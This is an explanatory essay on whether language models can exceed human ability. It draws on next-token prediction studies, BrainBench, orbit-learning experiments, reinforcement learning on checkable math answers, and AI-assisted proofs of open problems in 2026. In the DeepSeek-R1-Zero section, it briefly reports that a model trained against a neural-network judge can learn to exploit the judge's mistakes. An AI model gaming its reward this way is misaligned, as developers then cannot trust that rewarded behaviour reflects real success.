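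Suppose AlphaZero's chess training stops at a rating of 2500, about grandmaster level. A second network is trained on a complete record of AlphaZero's rise from 0 to 2500. Then, with its parameters fixed and no games to play, it has to keep improving until it reaches 3500. The record includes thousands of improvements, but the next ones depend on facts about chess that it doesn't contain, which AlphaZero would have found by playing millions more games. Someone who thinks the second network could succeed will probably want to let it play practice games, but this brings back the feedback that imitation was supposed to make unnecessary.

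The success of the low-temperature chess models doesn't refute this argument. Voting removes people's random mistakes, and combining specialists' facts yields only conclusions that already follow from the text. These may include many that nobody has noticed, but they can't settle a question that needs a new experiment.

### Predicting a text can be harder than writing it

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, replies that a predictor may need much more ability than the author of the text. (GPT is OpenAI's series of language models.) One of his examples is a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the two primes. A person can write the entry "8633, 89, 97" by multiplying 89 by 97, but a model given "8633" must find the factors to predict the rest. If it assigns equal probability to each of the 21 two-digit primes, its penalty on the first factor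 is $-\ln(1/21) \approx 3.04$. If it can factor, the penalty is close to zero. With large enough primes, no known method would find the factors in a reasonable time, yet writing the list would still be easy.

Much ordinary text is also harder to predict than to write. The results section of a scientific paper reports what happened in an experiment, which may have surprised the scientists themselves. A news story reports events that perhaps nobody could have foreseen. An author may spend days on a paragraph, but the model has to predict each word in a fixed number of steps, which Yudkowsky puts at about 200 for GPT-4.

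The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives a fuller example in *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*. In the late 1500s the astronomer Tycho Brahe carefully recorded the positions of the planets, but never found the laws behind them. Johannes Kepler later used Brahe's records to discover that planets move in ellipses. A model trained only on text written up to 1601 would have to predict each position in Brahe's journal. Mars usually drifts in one direction against the stars, but sometimes appears to move backward. A model that could work out when this would happen would get a lower penalty, so training would strengthen the parts of the model that made this possible. Brahe's ignorance of the laws would not limit what the model could learn, because the positions he recorded depended on how Mars actually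 moved.

The Brahe example weakens the claim that text contains no feedback from the world. Journals, laboratory reports and market prices all record such feedback, but they cover only the observations that people chose to make. A model trained on Brahe's records, for example, could not get new observations from him to test for an undiscovered planet.

Readers of Yudkowsky's essay disputed his statement that predicting text is a harder task than being human. Some pointed out that there is no maximum score for being human either, since a cleverer person does better at most tasks. Yudkowsky confirmed that he was making the more modest claim that the training task continues to reward improvement beyond human ability. The same is true of chess and of calculating the digits of pi. Yudkowsky's point refutes the claim that a model must stop at human level because humans wrote its training data,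 but it doesn't show that any real model will exceed that level.

A reward can also be too small to matter. Suppose one token in ten million records the position of a planet, and understanding orbits would cut a model's penalty on those tokens from 5 to 1. Its average penalty over all text would fall by 0.0000004. If the average penalty is 2, getting 0.1% better at ordinary words would reduce it by 0.002, which is 5,000 times as much. A model with limited capacity will learn the common patterns first, and may never learn orbits.

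Calling a language model a "predictor" does little to settle what it can do. Scott Alexander argues in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* that the label confuses two levels of description. He writes that a person's brain also predicts its next sensory inputs, at the same level where a language model predicts the next token, and nobody takes this as a limit on what people can think. The training task determines how a model is graded, but someone has to test the model to find out what it has learned in order to score well.

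### People against models at guessing the next word

*Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) compared people and models on the task the models are trained to do. In the first experiment, 60 people read random passages from the web one token at a time and guessed what came next. They made 18,530 guesses and got 29 percent right. GPT-3, OpenAI's largest published model in 2020, got 56 percent right on the same texts. A model with 125 million parameters, tiny by current standards, did better than every participant. Practice didn't help much. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and their scores stayed between 26 and 32 percent.

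Part of the gap arises because people are not used to tokens, the pieces into which software divides text. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap shrank considerably. They could not tell how much it shrank because they had excluded unfamiliar tokens and how much because they had changed which words they counted.

The second experiment measured probabilities, which are closer to what training rewards. Nobody can assign a probability to each of about 50,000 tokens, so the researchers showed people two candidates and asked how likely one was compared with the other. Such comparisons are enough to calculate a probability. If a person thinks "tea" is twice as likely as "coffee" and ten times as likely as "soup", and no other word is possible, her probability for "tea" is

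$$\frac{1}{1 + 0.5 + 0.1} = 0.625$$

To avoid asking about thousands of implausible words, the researchers used a small language model to choose the alternatives, then corrected for its choices. Fifty-four people made 1,640 comparisons. Their estimated perplexity, a measure of how poorly they predicted the real text, was higher than that of the smallest GPT-2 model, which has 117 million parameters. The estimate is rough because people could choose only 11 levels of confidence, from 1 to 99 percent, and some found the scoring hard to understand. Part of their poor result therefore reflects difficulty with probabilities rather than with language.

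By 2020, models had clearly passed people at next-word prediction, though they still wrote much less coherently. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one good continuation, while a predictor has to spread its probability correctly over all the plausible ones. Knowing thousands of rare names and how often each appears also helps prediction. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) cautions that the models' advantage may come from this broader knowledge, and that a model can predict well and still plan badly. The experiment therefore gives little reason to expect superhuman answers, but it does show that a model can become better than people at predicting what people write.

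### Predicting the results of experiments

Results sections are a better test of Yudkowsky's reply, because predicting what an experiment found is useful to scientists. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, built a test called BrainBench from 200 abstracts that the *Journal of Neuroscience* published in 2023. For each one, a neuroscientist wrote a second version with the same background and methods but a substantially different result. For example, the altered abstract might say that a treatment decreased activity in a brain region when the treatment had increased it. The task is to pick the real abstract, so random guessing would be right about half the time.

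The 171 human experts were right 63.4 percent of the time, or 66.2 percent when counting only answers from those in the top fifth for self-reported expertise on a given item. The 15 language models averaged 81.4 percent, and each beat the experts' average. Models with only 7 billion parameters did about as well as much larger ones.

The researchers didn't ask the models which abstract was real. They calculated each model's perplexity on both versions,

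$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i} \ln p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)$$

where $p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ is the probability the model gave to token $x_i$ after reading everything before it, and $t$ is the number of tokens. The version with the lower perplexity counted as the model's choice. Suppose a model gives the words in the real version an average penalty of 2.30 and those in the altered version 2.32. Their perplexities are 9.97 and 10.18, so the model has chosen correctly, though its preference is slight. Larger differences went with more correct choices, so the models' probabilities also indicated how far to trust them.

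Two checks make it unlikely that the models had memorized the papers. The models did no better on articles from early 2023 than on later ones, even though the earlier articles had more time to enter the training data. A small model trained from scratch on neuroscience papers, with the test articles excluded, also beat the experts. The models did much worse when they saw only the sentences with the results, so they were using the description of the methods and not just spotting clumsy edits.

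A model that learns from older papers and predicts newer results is a modest version of the Brahe example. In a follow-up, *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained 27 models from scratch on 20 years of neuroscience papers. The models had 124 million to 774 million parameters, and earlier models of that size had matched or exceeded the experts. Some were trained on text in reverse, yet they performed about as well on BrainBench as those trained on text in the normal order. Their skill therefore seems to come from learning which methods, brain regions and results tend to occur together across a literature too large for any person to read. It probably doesn't depend on following a scientific argument from premise to conclusion.

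The models' knowledge also seems to differ from the experts'. Items that were hard for one model tended to be hard for other models, with a correlation of 0.75, but the correlation between models and people was only 0.15. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* later combined human and model judgments, giving more weight to whichever was more confident, and the combination outperformed either alone.

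BrainBench provides limited evidence against a plateau. Choosing between two finished results is easier than producing one. Most papers in an established journal also extend existing work, so knowing the usual pattern helps a lot in choosing correctly. A result that overturned the pattern would be the most valuable to predict, but it should also be the hardest to predict with this method.

*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test, with 405 questions about experiments in physics, chemistry and biology published after March 2025. Some questions are multiple choice, and others ask for a number or a written prediction. Human experts got about 20 percent right. The 15 models, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, scored between 14 and 26 percent. The best models did slightly better than the experts but were still far too inaccurate to replace an experiment.

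The experts were much better than the models at judging when their predictions were likely to be right. They got about 5 percent right on questions they considered impossible to predict without running the experiment, and about 80 percent right on those they considered most predictable. The models' accuracy stayed near 20 percent regardless of their stated confidence. An expert can therefore skip the experiments whose results are obvious and run the others. Choosing experiments this way would be risky for anyone relying on the models.

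A comparison of AI research ideas had a similar outcome. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) gave models descriptions of two ideas and asked which had worked better in published tests. Leading models of the time, including OpenAI's o3, did no better than chance, even when they could look up related papers. The researchers attribute this to a failure to draw out what the models know, which would be consistent with BrainBench. But these later tests used models that had been trained further after pretraining, so they are weaker evidence about pretraining than BrainBench is.

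### What a model of orbits learned

The Brahe example relies on the assumption that good predictions require insight into what causes the data. Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested this with simulated planets in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained a 109-million-parameter network, with the same kind of design as a language model, on 10 million sequences of positions, each from a different solar system. The network predicted each new position as a token. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 means no error.

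The researchers then checked whether the network had learned anything like Newton's law of gravitation,

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

which gives the force $F$ between two bodies from their masses $m_1$ and $m_2$ and their distance $r$. They trained the network a little further on the true forces at 1 percent of the points in our own solar system's orbits, and had it predict the rest. A network that already represented the forces in some form should have needed only a few examples, but its predictions were poor. After similar training on a larger set of solar systems, the researchers used a program to search for a formula that fitted the network's predictions. It found a different formula for each of five samples, and none made physical sense. In one of them the force depended on the cosine of a cosine of a mass, and not on distance at all. When the same search used predictions from a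 simple model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, it recovered Newton's law every time.

Networks trained on the board game Othello had a similar weakness. They almost always predicted legal moves, but when Vafa and colleagues trained one to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board with exactly the same legal moves. The network had encoded little more than it needed to predict the next move.

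In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced much of the failure with planets to design choices. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 unrelated tokens, so it had to learn that token 3,000 lies next to token 3,001. It learned this only roughly, and without accurate distances it could hardly learn a law about distance. The researchers gave their own networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added small random errors during training so that the networks would learn to recover from their own mistakes.

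They then searched the networks' internal values for combinations that matched known physical quantities. A network given 100 earlier positions had in effect learned Kepler's description of orbits. It represented the size and shape of the ellipse almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ of about 0.998, but represented forces less accurately, at about 0.9. A network given only the last two positions had in effect learned Newton's description, with an $R^2$ of 0.999 for forces and about 0.9 for the ellipse. Two positions are enough to calculate a planet's velocity but not to draw its orbit, so this network had to calculate how gravity would change the planet's motion.

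Kepler's version made better predictions, because fitting a curve to many points averages out the errors in each. Training on prediction therefore favored Kepler's description over Newton's explanation. Newton's version appeared only after researchers who already knew the law had restricted the network to suit it.

This supports part of the Brahe example. A model trained to predict planetary positions can learn the ellipses that Brahe never found, and so learn more than Brahe knew. But Newton's law also covers the tides, falling apples and spacecraft, and training on a journal of planetary positions doesn't reward a model for being right about those. It is uncertain how far the result extends to language models, since these networks saw only coordinates. A language model also reads about tides and apples, so its training rewards finding an idea that covers them all.

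### Why a better predictor may give ordinary answers

Even when a model has learned something that people don't know, its answers may not reveal it. Yudkowsky compares a text predictor to an actress who plays a person by working out which mistakes that person would make. She can reproduce every mistake accurately without being prone to any of them. Someone who judged her intelligence from her lines alone would underestimate it.

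A base model has to infer from the prompt what kind of text it is reading and what kind of person wrote it. The probability it gives to an answer $y$ after a prompt $c$ is, ideally,

$$P(y \mid c) = \sum_i P(i \mid c)\, f_i(y \mid c)$$

where $P(i \mid c)$ is the probability that an author of type $i$ is writing and $f_i(y \mid c)$ is the probability that such an author would give that answer. Suppose 30 percent of beginners answer a certain statistics question correctly and the other 70 percent all make the same mistake, while experts are right 95 percent of the time and otherwise make that mistake too. The wording around the question then changes the answer.

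| Where the question seems to appear | Beginner is writing | Expert is writing | Right answer | Popular mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A homework forum | 80% | 20% | 43% | 57% |
| A textbook's answer key | 10% | 90% | 88.5% | 11.5% |

The model has the same knowledge in both cases. Lowering the temperature makes its answers on the forum worse, because it then gives the popular mistake every time. A user who writes carelessly may get a careless answer for the same reason.

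Such wording can make a model imitate a particular kind of author in the training data, but it can't easily make the model write better than all of them. For example, nearly all past pages that claimed to introduce a correct proof of a famous unsolved problem contained mistakes or were fiction. Given a prompt that makes this claim, a good predictor would therefore continue with a flawed proof, even if it could find a sound one. Chess models have a comparable limit. Allie did not play like a 2500-rated player just because researchers entered that rating.

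It also matters whether the next words depend on the world or on someone's opinion. After "I expect the drug will", a model should predict what people believe about the drug. After "Patients who received the drug", in the results section of a paper, it should predict what happened to them. BrainBench used the second kind of text, which may help explain why the models did so well. Cunningham's example of predicting where Venus will be depends on the same distinction. Even results sections give a skewed picture of the world, though, because journals prefer to publish striking results, and a good predictor will reproduce that skew.

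On BrainBench, base models scored roughly 2 to 4 percentage points higher than versions of the same models trained for conversation. Luo and colleagues suspect that conversational training interferes with scientific inference. They also warn that asking a model for its opinion may give less reliable judgments than reading its probabilities directly. In SciPredict, background facts that experts had selected raised the models' accuracy by about 3 points on average, while background that the models wrote for themselves often lowered it. The models evidently had trouble recognizing which parts of their own knowledge were relevant.

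A plateau in the quality of a model's answers is therefore poor evidence that its knowledge has stopped growing. But a user who needs a cure or a proof gains nothing from ability that stays hidden. Pretraining provides no general way to elicit that ability, since it never rewards a correct answer that the text's author would not have given. Reinforcement learning on checked answers provides one by rewarding answers for being correct.

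### The appetite for data

Language models need far more text than people do to reach a similar level. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts the Dwarkesh Podcast, compares the amounts in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026). A person who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour takes in about 200 million by adulthood. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. A model trained on 10 trillion tokens has processed 50,000 times as much text as a young adult, and one trained on 200 trillion has processed a million times as much.

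One objection is that evolution did most of a person's training in advance. Patel replies that the human genome holds about 3 gigabytes, of which only 1 or 2 percent codes for proteins, whereas a leading model's parameters take up terabytes. Evolution may have found a very good way of learning, but the genome is too small to store the results of so much training. Another objection is that people take in far more than words. Patel estimates that a person takes in the equivalent of tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood if sight and the other senses are counted, which would make the gap much smaller. He answers that people born blind or deaf are as intelligent as anyone else, so the extra data can't be what makes humans intelligent.

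A third objection is that larger models learn more from each token, and the brain has about 100 trillion connections to a leading model's 5 trillion or so parameters. To estimate how much size could help, Patel uses a formula that DeepMind researchers published in 2022 with a model called Chinchilla:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{B}{D^{0.28}}$$

Here $L$ is the average prediction penalty, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. $E$ is the penalty that would remain for a perfect predictor, because people's choice of words is partly unpredictable, and $A$ and $B$ are constants. When developers divide their computing power between model size and data in the best way, the second term is about 0.82 times the third. An infinitely large model would reduce the second term to zero, so the third could grow by a factor of 1.82 while $L$ stayed the same. The model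 would then need $1.82^{1/0.28} \approx 8.5$ times less data. Patel rounds this to ten, which is far smaller than the gap of 50,000 or more. He concludes that people must learn in a fundamentally more efficient way.

The formula also suggests how progress could plateau. Halving the third term takes about 12 times as much text. If developers have already used most of the good text, as Silver and Sutton believe, they can't find 12 times more, and pretraining will bring diminishing returns however large the models become. But the formula doesn't connect the stopping point with human ability. A shortage of data could halt progress below human level in one subject and far above it in another, depending on how much people have written about each.

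The shortage should matter most in new fields. A good graduate student can read 20 papers on a new topic and begin to contribute, but a model that needs thousands of examples of each idea may still be making elementary mistakes. Patel sees the same problem outside research. He thinks many jobs, including software engineering, regularly involve situations unlike anything in the training data.

Inefficient learning is much less of a problem for common tasks. A person who had to read every public program on the internet to become a competent programmer could not finish within a working lifetime. A model can do that reading in months, and its developer can then spread the cost over billions of conversations. As long as there is enough data, inefficient learning makes a skill more expensive to train but doesn't limit how good the model can become at it.

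AlphaGo Zero also learned slowly by human standards, but it could always generate more games, and better ones as it improved. Human text doesn't grow in this way, so a language model needs another source of new and better examples. Mathematics offers one, because a computer can check whether an answer or a proof is correct.

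## Mathematics: language models trained on answers that can be checked

### How a model learns from its own attempts

A language model can produce its own training examples if a program can mark its work. The developer supplies problems and their answers but no worked solutions, and training repeats five steps:

1. The model writes a group of solutions to one problem, sampling at random so that they differ.
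2. A program compares each final answer with the correct one and assigns a reward, such as 1 for right and 0 for wrong.
3. The training software calculates how far each reward lies above or below the group's average.
4. It adjusts the model's parameters to make every token in the above-average solutions more probable and every token in the below-average ones less probable.
5. The updated model attempts new problems.

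*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero this way. The researchers started from a base model and skipped the usual stage of imitating solutions written by people, because they suspected that human ways of reasoning might limit what the model could find. R1-Zero is therefore a rough counterpart of AlphaGo Zero, although its base model had already learned from a huge amount of human text.

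R1-Zero wrote 16 solutions to each problem. If $r_i$ is the reward for solution $i$, its group-relative score is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards differ. Suppose four solutions are right and twelve are wrong. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each right solution scores $0.75/0.433 \approx 1.73$ and each wrong one scores $-0.25/0.433 \approx -0.58$. The scores change with the number of successes as follows.

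| Right solutions out of 16 | Score of a right solution | Score of a wrong solution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to score | 0 |
| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | 0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | none to score |

A rare success gets a much higher score than a routine one, so training most strongly reinforces solutions the model rarely finds. If all 16 attempts at a problem succeed or all 16 fail, the model learns nothing from it. The method is also crude, because every token in a solution gets the same score, including those in any mistaken steps before the right answer.

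Two limits keep the changes small. One caps how much a single update can gain by changing a token's probability, and the other penalizes the model for moving away from an earlier copy of itself. DeepSeek replaced that copy with the latest version every 400 steps, so R1-Zero could move far from its starting point in stages. AlphaStar, by contrast, was penalized throughout training for departing from human play.

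Fixed rules determined all of R1-Zero's rewards. For mathematics problems, a program checked whether the right answer appeared in a specified place, and for programming problems, it ran the code on test cases. The rules also rewarded correct formatting. DeepSeek chose not to use a second neural network as a judge, because in large-scale training a model can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

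R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, with 32 problems per step and 16 solutions per problem, so it generated about 5.3 million solutions. That is slightly more than the number of games AlphaGo Zero played against itself in its three-day run.

DeepSeek tracked the model's progress on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. Before this training, the model solved 15.6 percent of the problems on a single attempt. Afterward it solved 77.9 percent, or about twelve questions on a 15-question paper instead of about two. When DeepSeek took the most common answer from 16 attempts, the score was 86.7 percent, far above the average for human contestants.

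R1-Zero's solutions also became longer during training. The model more often rechecked earlier steps or tried another approach, and at one point the word "wait" suddenly became much more common. DeepSeek had not given it examples of this behavior at this stage. The base model's training text presumably included people correcting themselves, and rewarding right answers made such corrections more frequent. Nothing rewarded clear writing, so R1-Zero's solutions were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. DeepSeek therefore brought back human examples when it trained the final product, DeepSeek-R1.

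### Did the base model already have the ability?

Training with a verifier can make a model's rare correct solutions more probable, which lowering the temperature can't do. Suppose a model solves a problem correctly 2 percent of the time and gives the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. A vote among its attempts will almost always choose the wrong answer. But a group of 16 attempts has a 28 percent chance of containing at least one correct solution, and when it does, training makes that solution more probable.

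The right solution still has to appear before training can reward it. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested whether this training gives models new abilities or only makes them use their existing ones more reliably. Their measure was pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of $k$ attempts is right. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability $p$, then

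$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

On a test with two problems, a base model might solve the first 10 percent of the time and the second 2 percent. Reinforcement learning could then raise the first figure to 90 percent but lower the second to zero.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 45% |
| 10 | 42% | 50% |
| 128 | 96% | 50% |

The trained model is much better for a user who wants one answer, but the base model can solve more of the test if someone checks 128 attempts.

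Yue and colleagues found this pattern in models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, in mathematics, programming and image interpretation. The trained models solved more problems when allowed one attempt at each, but the base models overtook them when allowed tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percent more problems within 128 attempts than its trained version. As training went on, the single-attempt score rose while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell.

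Lucky guesses could have produced the same pattern, because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999 and 1,024 random guesses have a 64 percent chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. For 25 such problems from a school-level set, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 and the trained model to 23. For six from AIME, the figures were five and four. These samples are small, but the result was the same in programming, where a program is very unlikely to pass every test by luck.

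They concluded that the base model limits what this kind of training can achieve. A model could gain new ways of reasoning through distillation, in which it learns from a stronger model's output, much as DeepMind's chess network learned from Stockfish. Even if they are right, the limit could be above human level. A base model's rare best attempts may be better than anything its human sources wrote, and a verifier can pick them out.

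Researchers at Nvidia argued the opposite in 2025 with ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning). They trained a small model for much longer and on more varied tasks, and found that it could solve some problems that its base model failed on every attempt. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) takes the same position in its title. A curriculum is a planned order of problems, usually from easy to hard.

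The order of problems could matter because of the group-relative score. If a model solves a hard problem once in 10,000 attempts, only about one group in 625 contains a success to learn from. If practice on easier problems first raises its chance to one in 50, more than a quarter of groups do. The model can therefore learn later in training from problems it almost never solved at the start. Yue and colleagues studied fairly short training on problems of fixed difficulty, which left little opportunity for this kind of progress.

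The distinction matters less in practice for long proofs. Suppose a proof has 50 steps. A base model that gets each step right 70 percent of the time will complete the proof about once in 55 million attempts. If training raises its reliability to 99 percent per step, it will succeed 61 percent of the time. The base model could arguably already write the proof, but nobody would pay for 55 million attempts. Yue and colleagues stopped at about a thousand attempts because, as they acknowledge, random typing would eventually produce any proof.

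Only the leading laboratories can repeat that comparison on the strongest models of 2026, because the base models aren't public. The best evidence from that year is therefore indirect. Laboratories gave their models problems that no person had solved, so neither the training text nor an answer key contained a solution.

### From school contests to open problems

DeepMind entered the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for high-school students, in 2024. The contest has six problems worth seven points each. ZME Science's *DeepMind AI Matches Top Students in Solving Math Olympiad Problems* reports that two DeepMind programs together scored 28, one point below the gold-medal threshold. One of them, AlphaProof, spent three days on its three problems, while students had two sessions of four and a half hours.

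AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, a formal language with a proof checker. It learned by reinforcement learning on about 80 million formal statements, according to Dong-Ilbo's *AI, 수학 ‘100년 난제’ 해법 제시* (2025). While working on a hard problem, it also generated millions of similar problems and trained on them. Like an evenly matched opponent in self-play, these variants gave the program a challenge it could sometimes overcome.

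In July 2025 DeepMind used a general language model, Gemini Deep Think, instead. It solved five of the six problems completely, earning 35 points and a gold medal, and OpenAI's model also reached gold-medal level. Deep Think wrote its proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. The mathematician Sang-il Oum told Dong-A Ilbo that this made it faster, because it could cite known theorems, while AlphaProof had to prove from scratch any theorem missing from Lean's library.

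Winning a gold medal is still far from doing research. Another DeepMind system, AlphaEvolve, uses a language model to write many candidate solutions as computer code, then keeps and varies the best. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that mathematicians tried it on 67 research problems in 2025. It slightly improved on the best known result in 23 and matched it in 36. Javier Gómez-Serrano, one of the mathematicians, said an expert could have obtained any single one of the results in a few months. In November 2025 the mathematician Kyu-Hwan Lee told Dong-A Ilbo that AI was about as good as a bright graduate student and might reach the level of a postdoc within a few years.

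It took much less time than that. In an interview with the research group Epoch AI early in 2026, the number theorist Daniel Litt still named an Olympiad gold as a good baseline for what AI could do. That June, thirty mathematicians met at Harvard to grade AI solutions to ten research problems in a test called First Proof. Seven of the problems received a passing solution from at least one of four AI systems, according to Johnson's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*.

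In July AI users announced that two old conjectures, one of them 153 years old, were false, according to the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge. On August 1 OpenAI published ten results from an unreleased model. The tokens needed to find all ten would have cost about $2,000 at an existing model's prices, according to the company's announcement, which thezvi quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. People then used the same model to write up the arguments as papers.

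OpenAI's next target was the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down and predict, for example, an infinite speed. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth a million dollars. On September 8, after about a week's work by some 10,000 AI agents, the company announced a proof that the equations can break down. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) puts the cost in the millions of dollars. The proof relied on a specially designed outside force on the fluid, so it didn't answer the main version of the question. Globes' *מאות שנות מחקר, שבוע של תגליות* reports that in November the mathematicians Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University presented a solution without such a force.

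The largest release came on October 6. OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372 of them. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, break them down as follows:

- OpenAI listed 63 percent as full solutions and another 27 percent as solutions of special cases.
- 42 percent came with a complete proof in Lean.
- 21 percent were counterexamples, which disprove a general claim by exhibiting one case where it fails.
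- Each result took about three hours of computing on average, at a very rough cost of $100 to $1,000.

By October 10 OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for new mathematics. The model fully solved only about 6 percent of the problems it received. But it produced more than 200 full solutions, while few mathematicians solve even one well-known open problem in a year.

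Mathematicians recognized some of the methods. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes a favorite trick that replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a distant field. OpenAI's model used this trick, along with two papers that developed it, to solve two seemingly unrelated problems. A model can combine specialists' knowledge in a similar way through imitation alone, but OpenAI's model also had to find out where the trick would work.

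### How the November proofs came about

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeta function, whose zeros determine how far the number of primes can stray from mathematicians' estimates. It states that all the zeros of a certain kind lie on a single line. Anthropic asked Claude to attempt the problem in the summer of 2026. Claude failed, but it raised the share of these zeros known to lie on the line from at least 41.6 percent to at least 67.2 percent, according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026). Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said in August that the hypothesis was no closer to a proof.

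Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis on November 20, after about six weeks of work with internal Claude models. thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* reprints part of Alpöge's account of who did what. Alpöge says he had the idea of combining two methods that worked in a simpler setting, and found the corresponding situation for the real problem. He says Claude then supplied dozens of ideas that astonished him, and was far ahead of him by the end.

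He gives one example. An older argument proves a counterpart of the hypothesis for number systems built from polynomials. It counts how many times a root repeats, which a derivative can detect, but whole numbers have no derivative. Using ideas from the simpler setting, Alpöge and Claude looked for a substitute in a chain of theta lifts, constructions that turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested how long the chain should be. For a sum over the whole numbers up to $X$, the length is $\sqrt{X}$, so a sum up to a million needs a chain of length one thousand.

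The proof had 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. A day later, members of the Lean community confirmed it was correct. They checked that every file compiled, that the final statement matched the Riemann hypothesis and that the proof used no unproven assumptions, as Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* reports. Checking the final statement matters because Lean will also accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. Within about two weeks, people had shortened the proof to 300,000 lines and then to 76,000, according to Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?*.

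Alpöge and Claude produced this proof together. The mathematician Steven Strogatz compared Alpöge to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse" in a news report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*. But Alpöge could not have checked every step himself, and he admitted that he didn't yet understand all the arguments. The mathematician Brian Conrad called it outrageous to publish a proof in that state. The episode shows that an expert and an AI can together prove something no person had proved, with the AI doing much of the inventing. How far Claude would have got without someone to choose the direction is still unknown.

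People contributed less to the result that followed on November 23. For a two-by-two table of numbers with rows $a, b$ and $c, d$, the determinant is $ad - bc$ and the permanent is $ad + bc$. The formulas for larger tables have many more terms, over six billion for a 13-by-13 table. A standard shortcut finds the determinant of a table that size with fewer than a thousand multiplications and divisions. In 1979 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no such shortcut, meaning that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute it grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size. Specialists write this conjecture as VP ≠ VNP.

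Anthropic published a 70-page proof and named an internal research version of Claude as its author. The company wrote in its notes that the model made the discovery and that no human mathematician had checked the proof, according to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*. OpenAI published its own AI-written proof about six hours later. The two proofs take different approaches, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків*, so the success did not depend on one lucky idea. Both companies included a version in Lean, and three separately written checkers accepted Anthropic's, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*.

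The next day OpenAI published nine more papers. One settled how fast the number of steps needed to multiply two square tables of numbers must grow with their size, a question open since 1969. Doubling the tables' width multiplies the number of steps by eight with the school method. OpenAI's model proved that, for large tables, the best possible method multiplies it by about 4.8. According to Root.cz, several of that week's results share a new framework based on the geometry of tensors, which are tables with more than two dimensions. AI had therefore begun to develop methods for many problems as well as solve individual ones.

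It is still unclear how much of this is new mathematics. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, found many familiar ideas in OpenAI's October proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, though nobody had managed to combine them before. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* reports that the November proof first struck him as completely different. Specialists will know more once they turn the code into an argument people can read.

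### Counting solved problems

Famous successes may be a misleading sample because laboratories choose which results to announce. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) therefore starts from a list of open problems, ranked by how often mathematical papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the six months before December 2026, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 combined. In that earlier period, the average was below one a year, and no year had more than four.

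djbinder also tested the suspicion that AI mainly finds counterexamples, which a computer can sometimes discover by trying a great many cases. Among the 300 most-mentioned problems, counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human results over the previous decade. The 21 percent in OpenAI's October release is almost the same. So AI does not owe its record to an unusual share of the kind of result that suits brute force.

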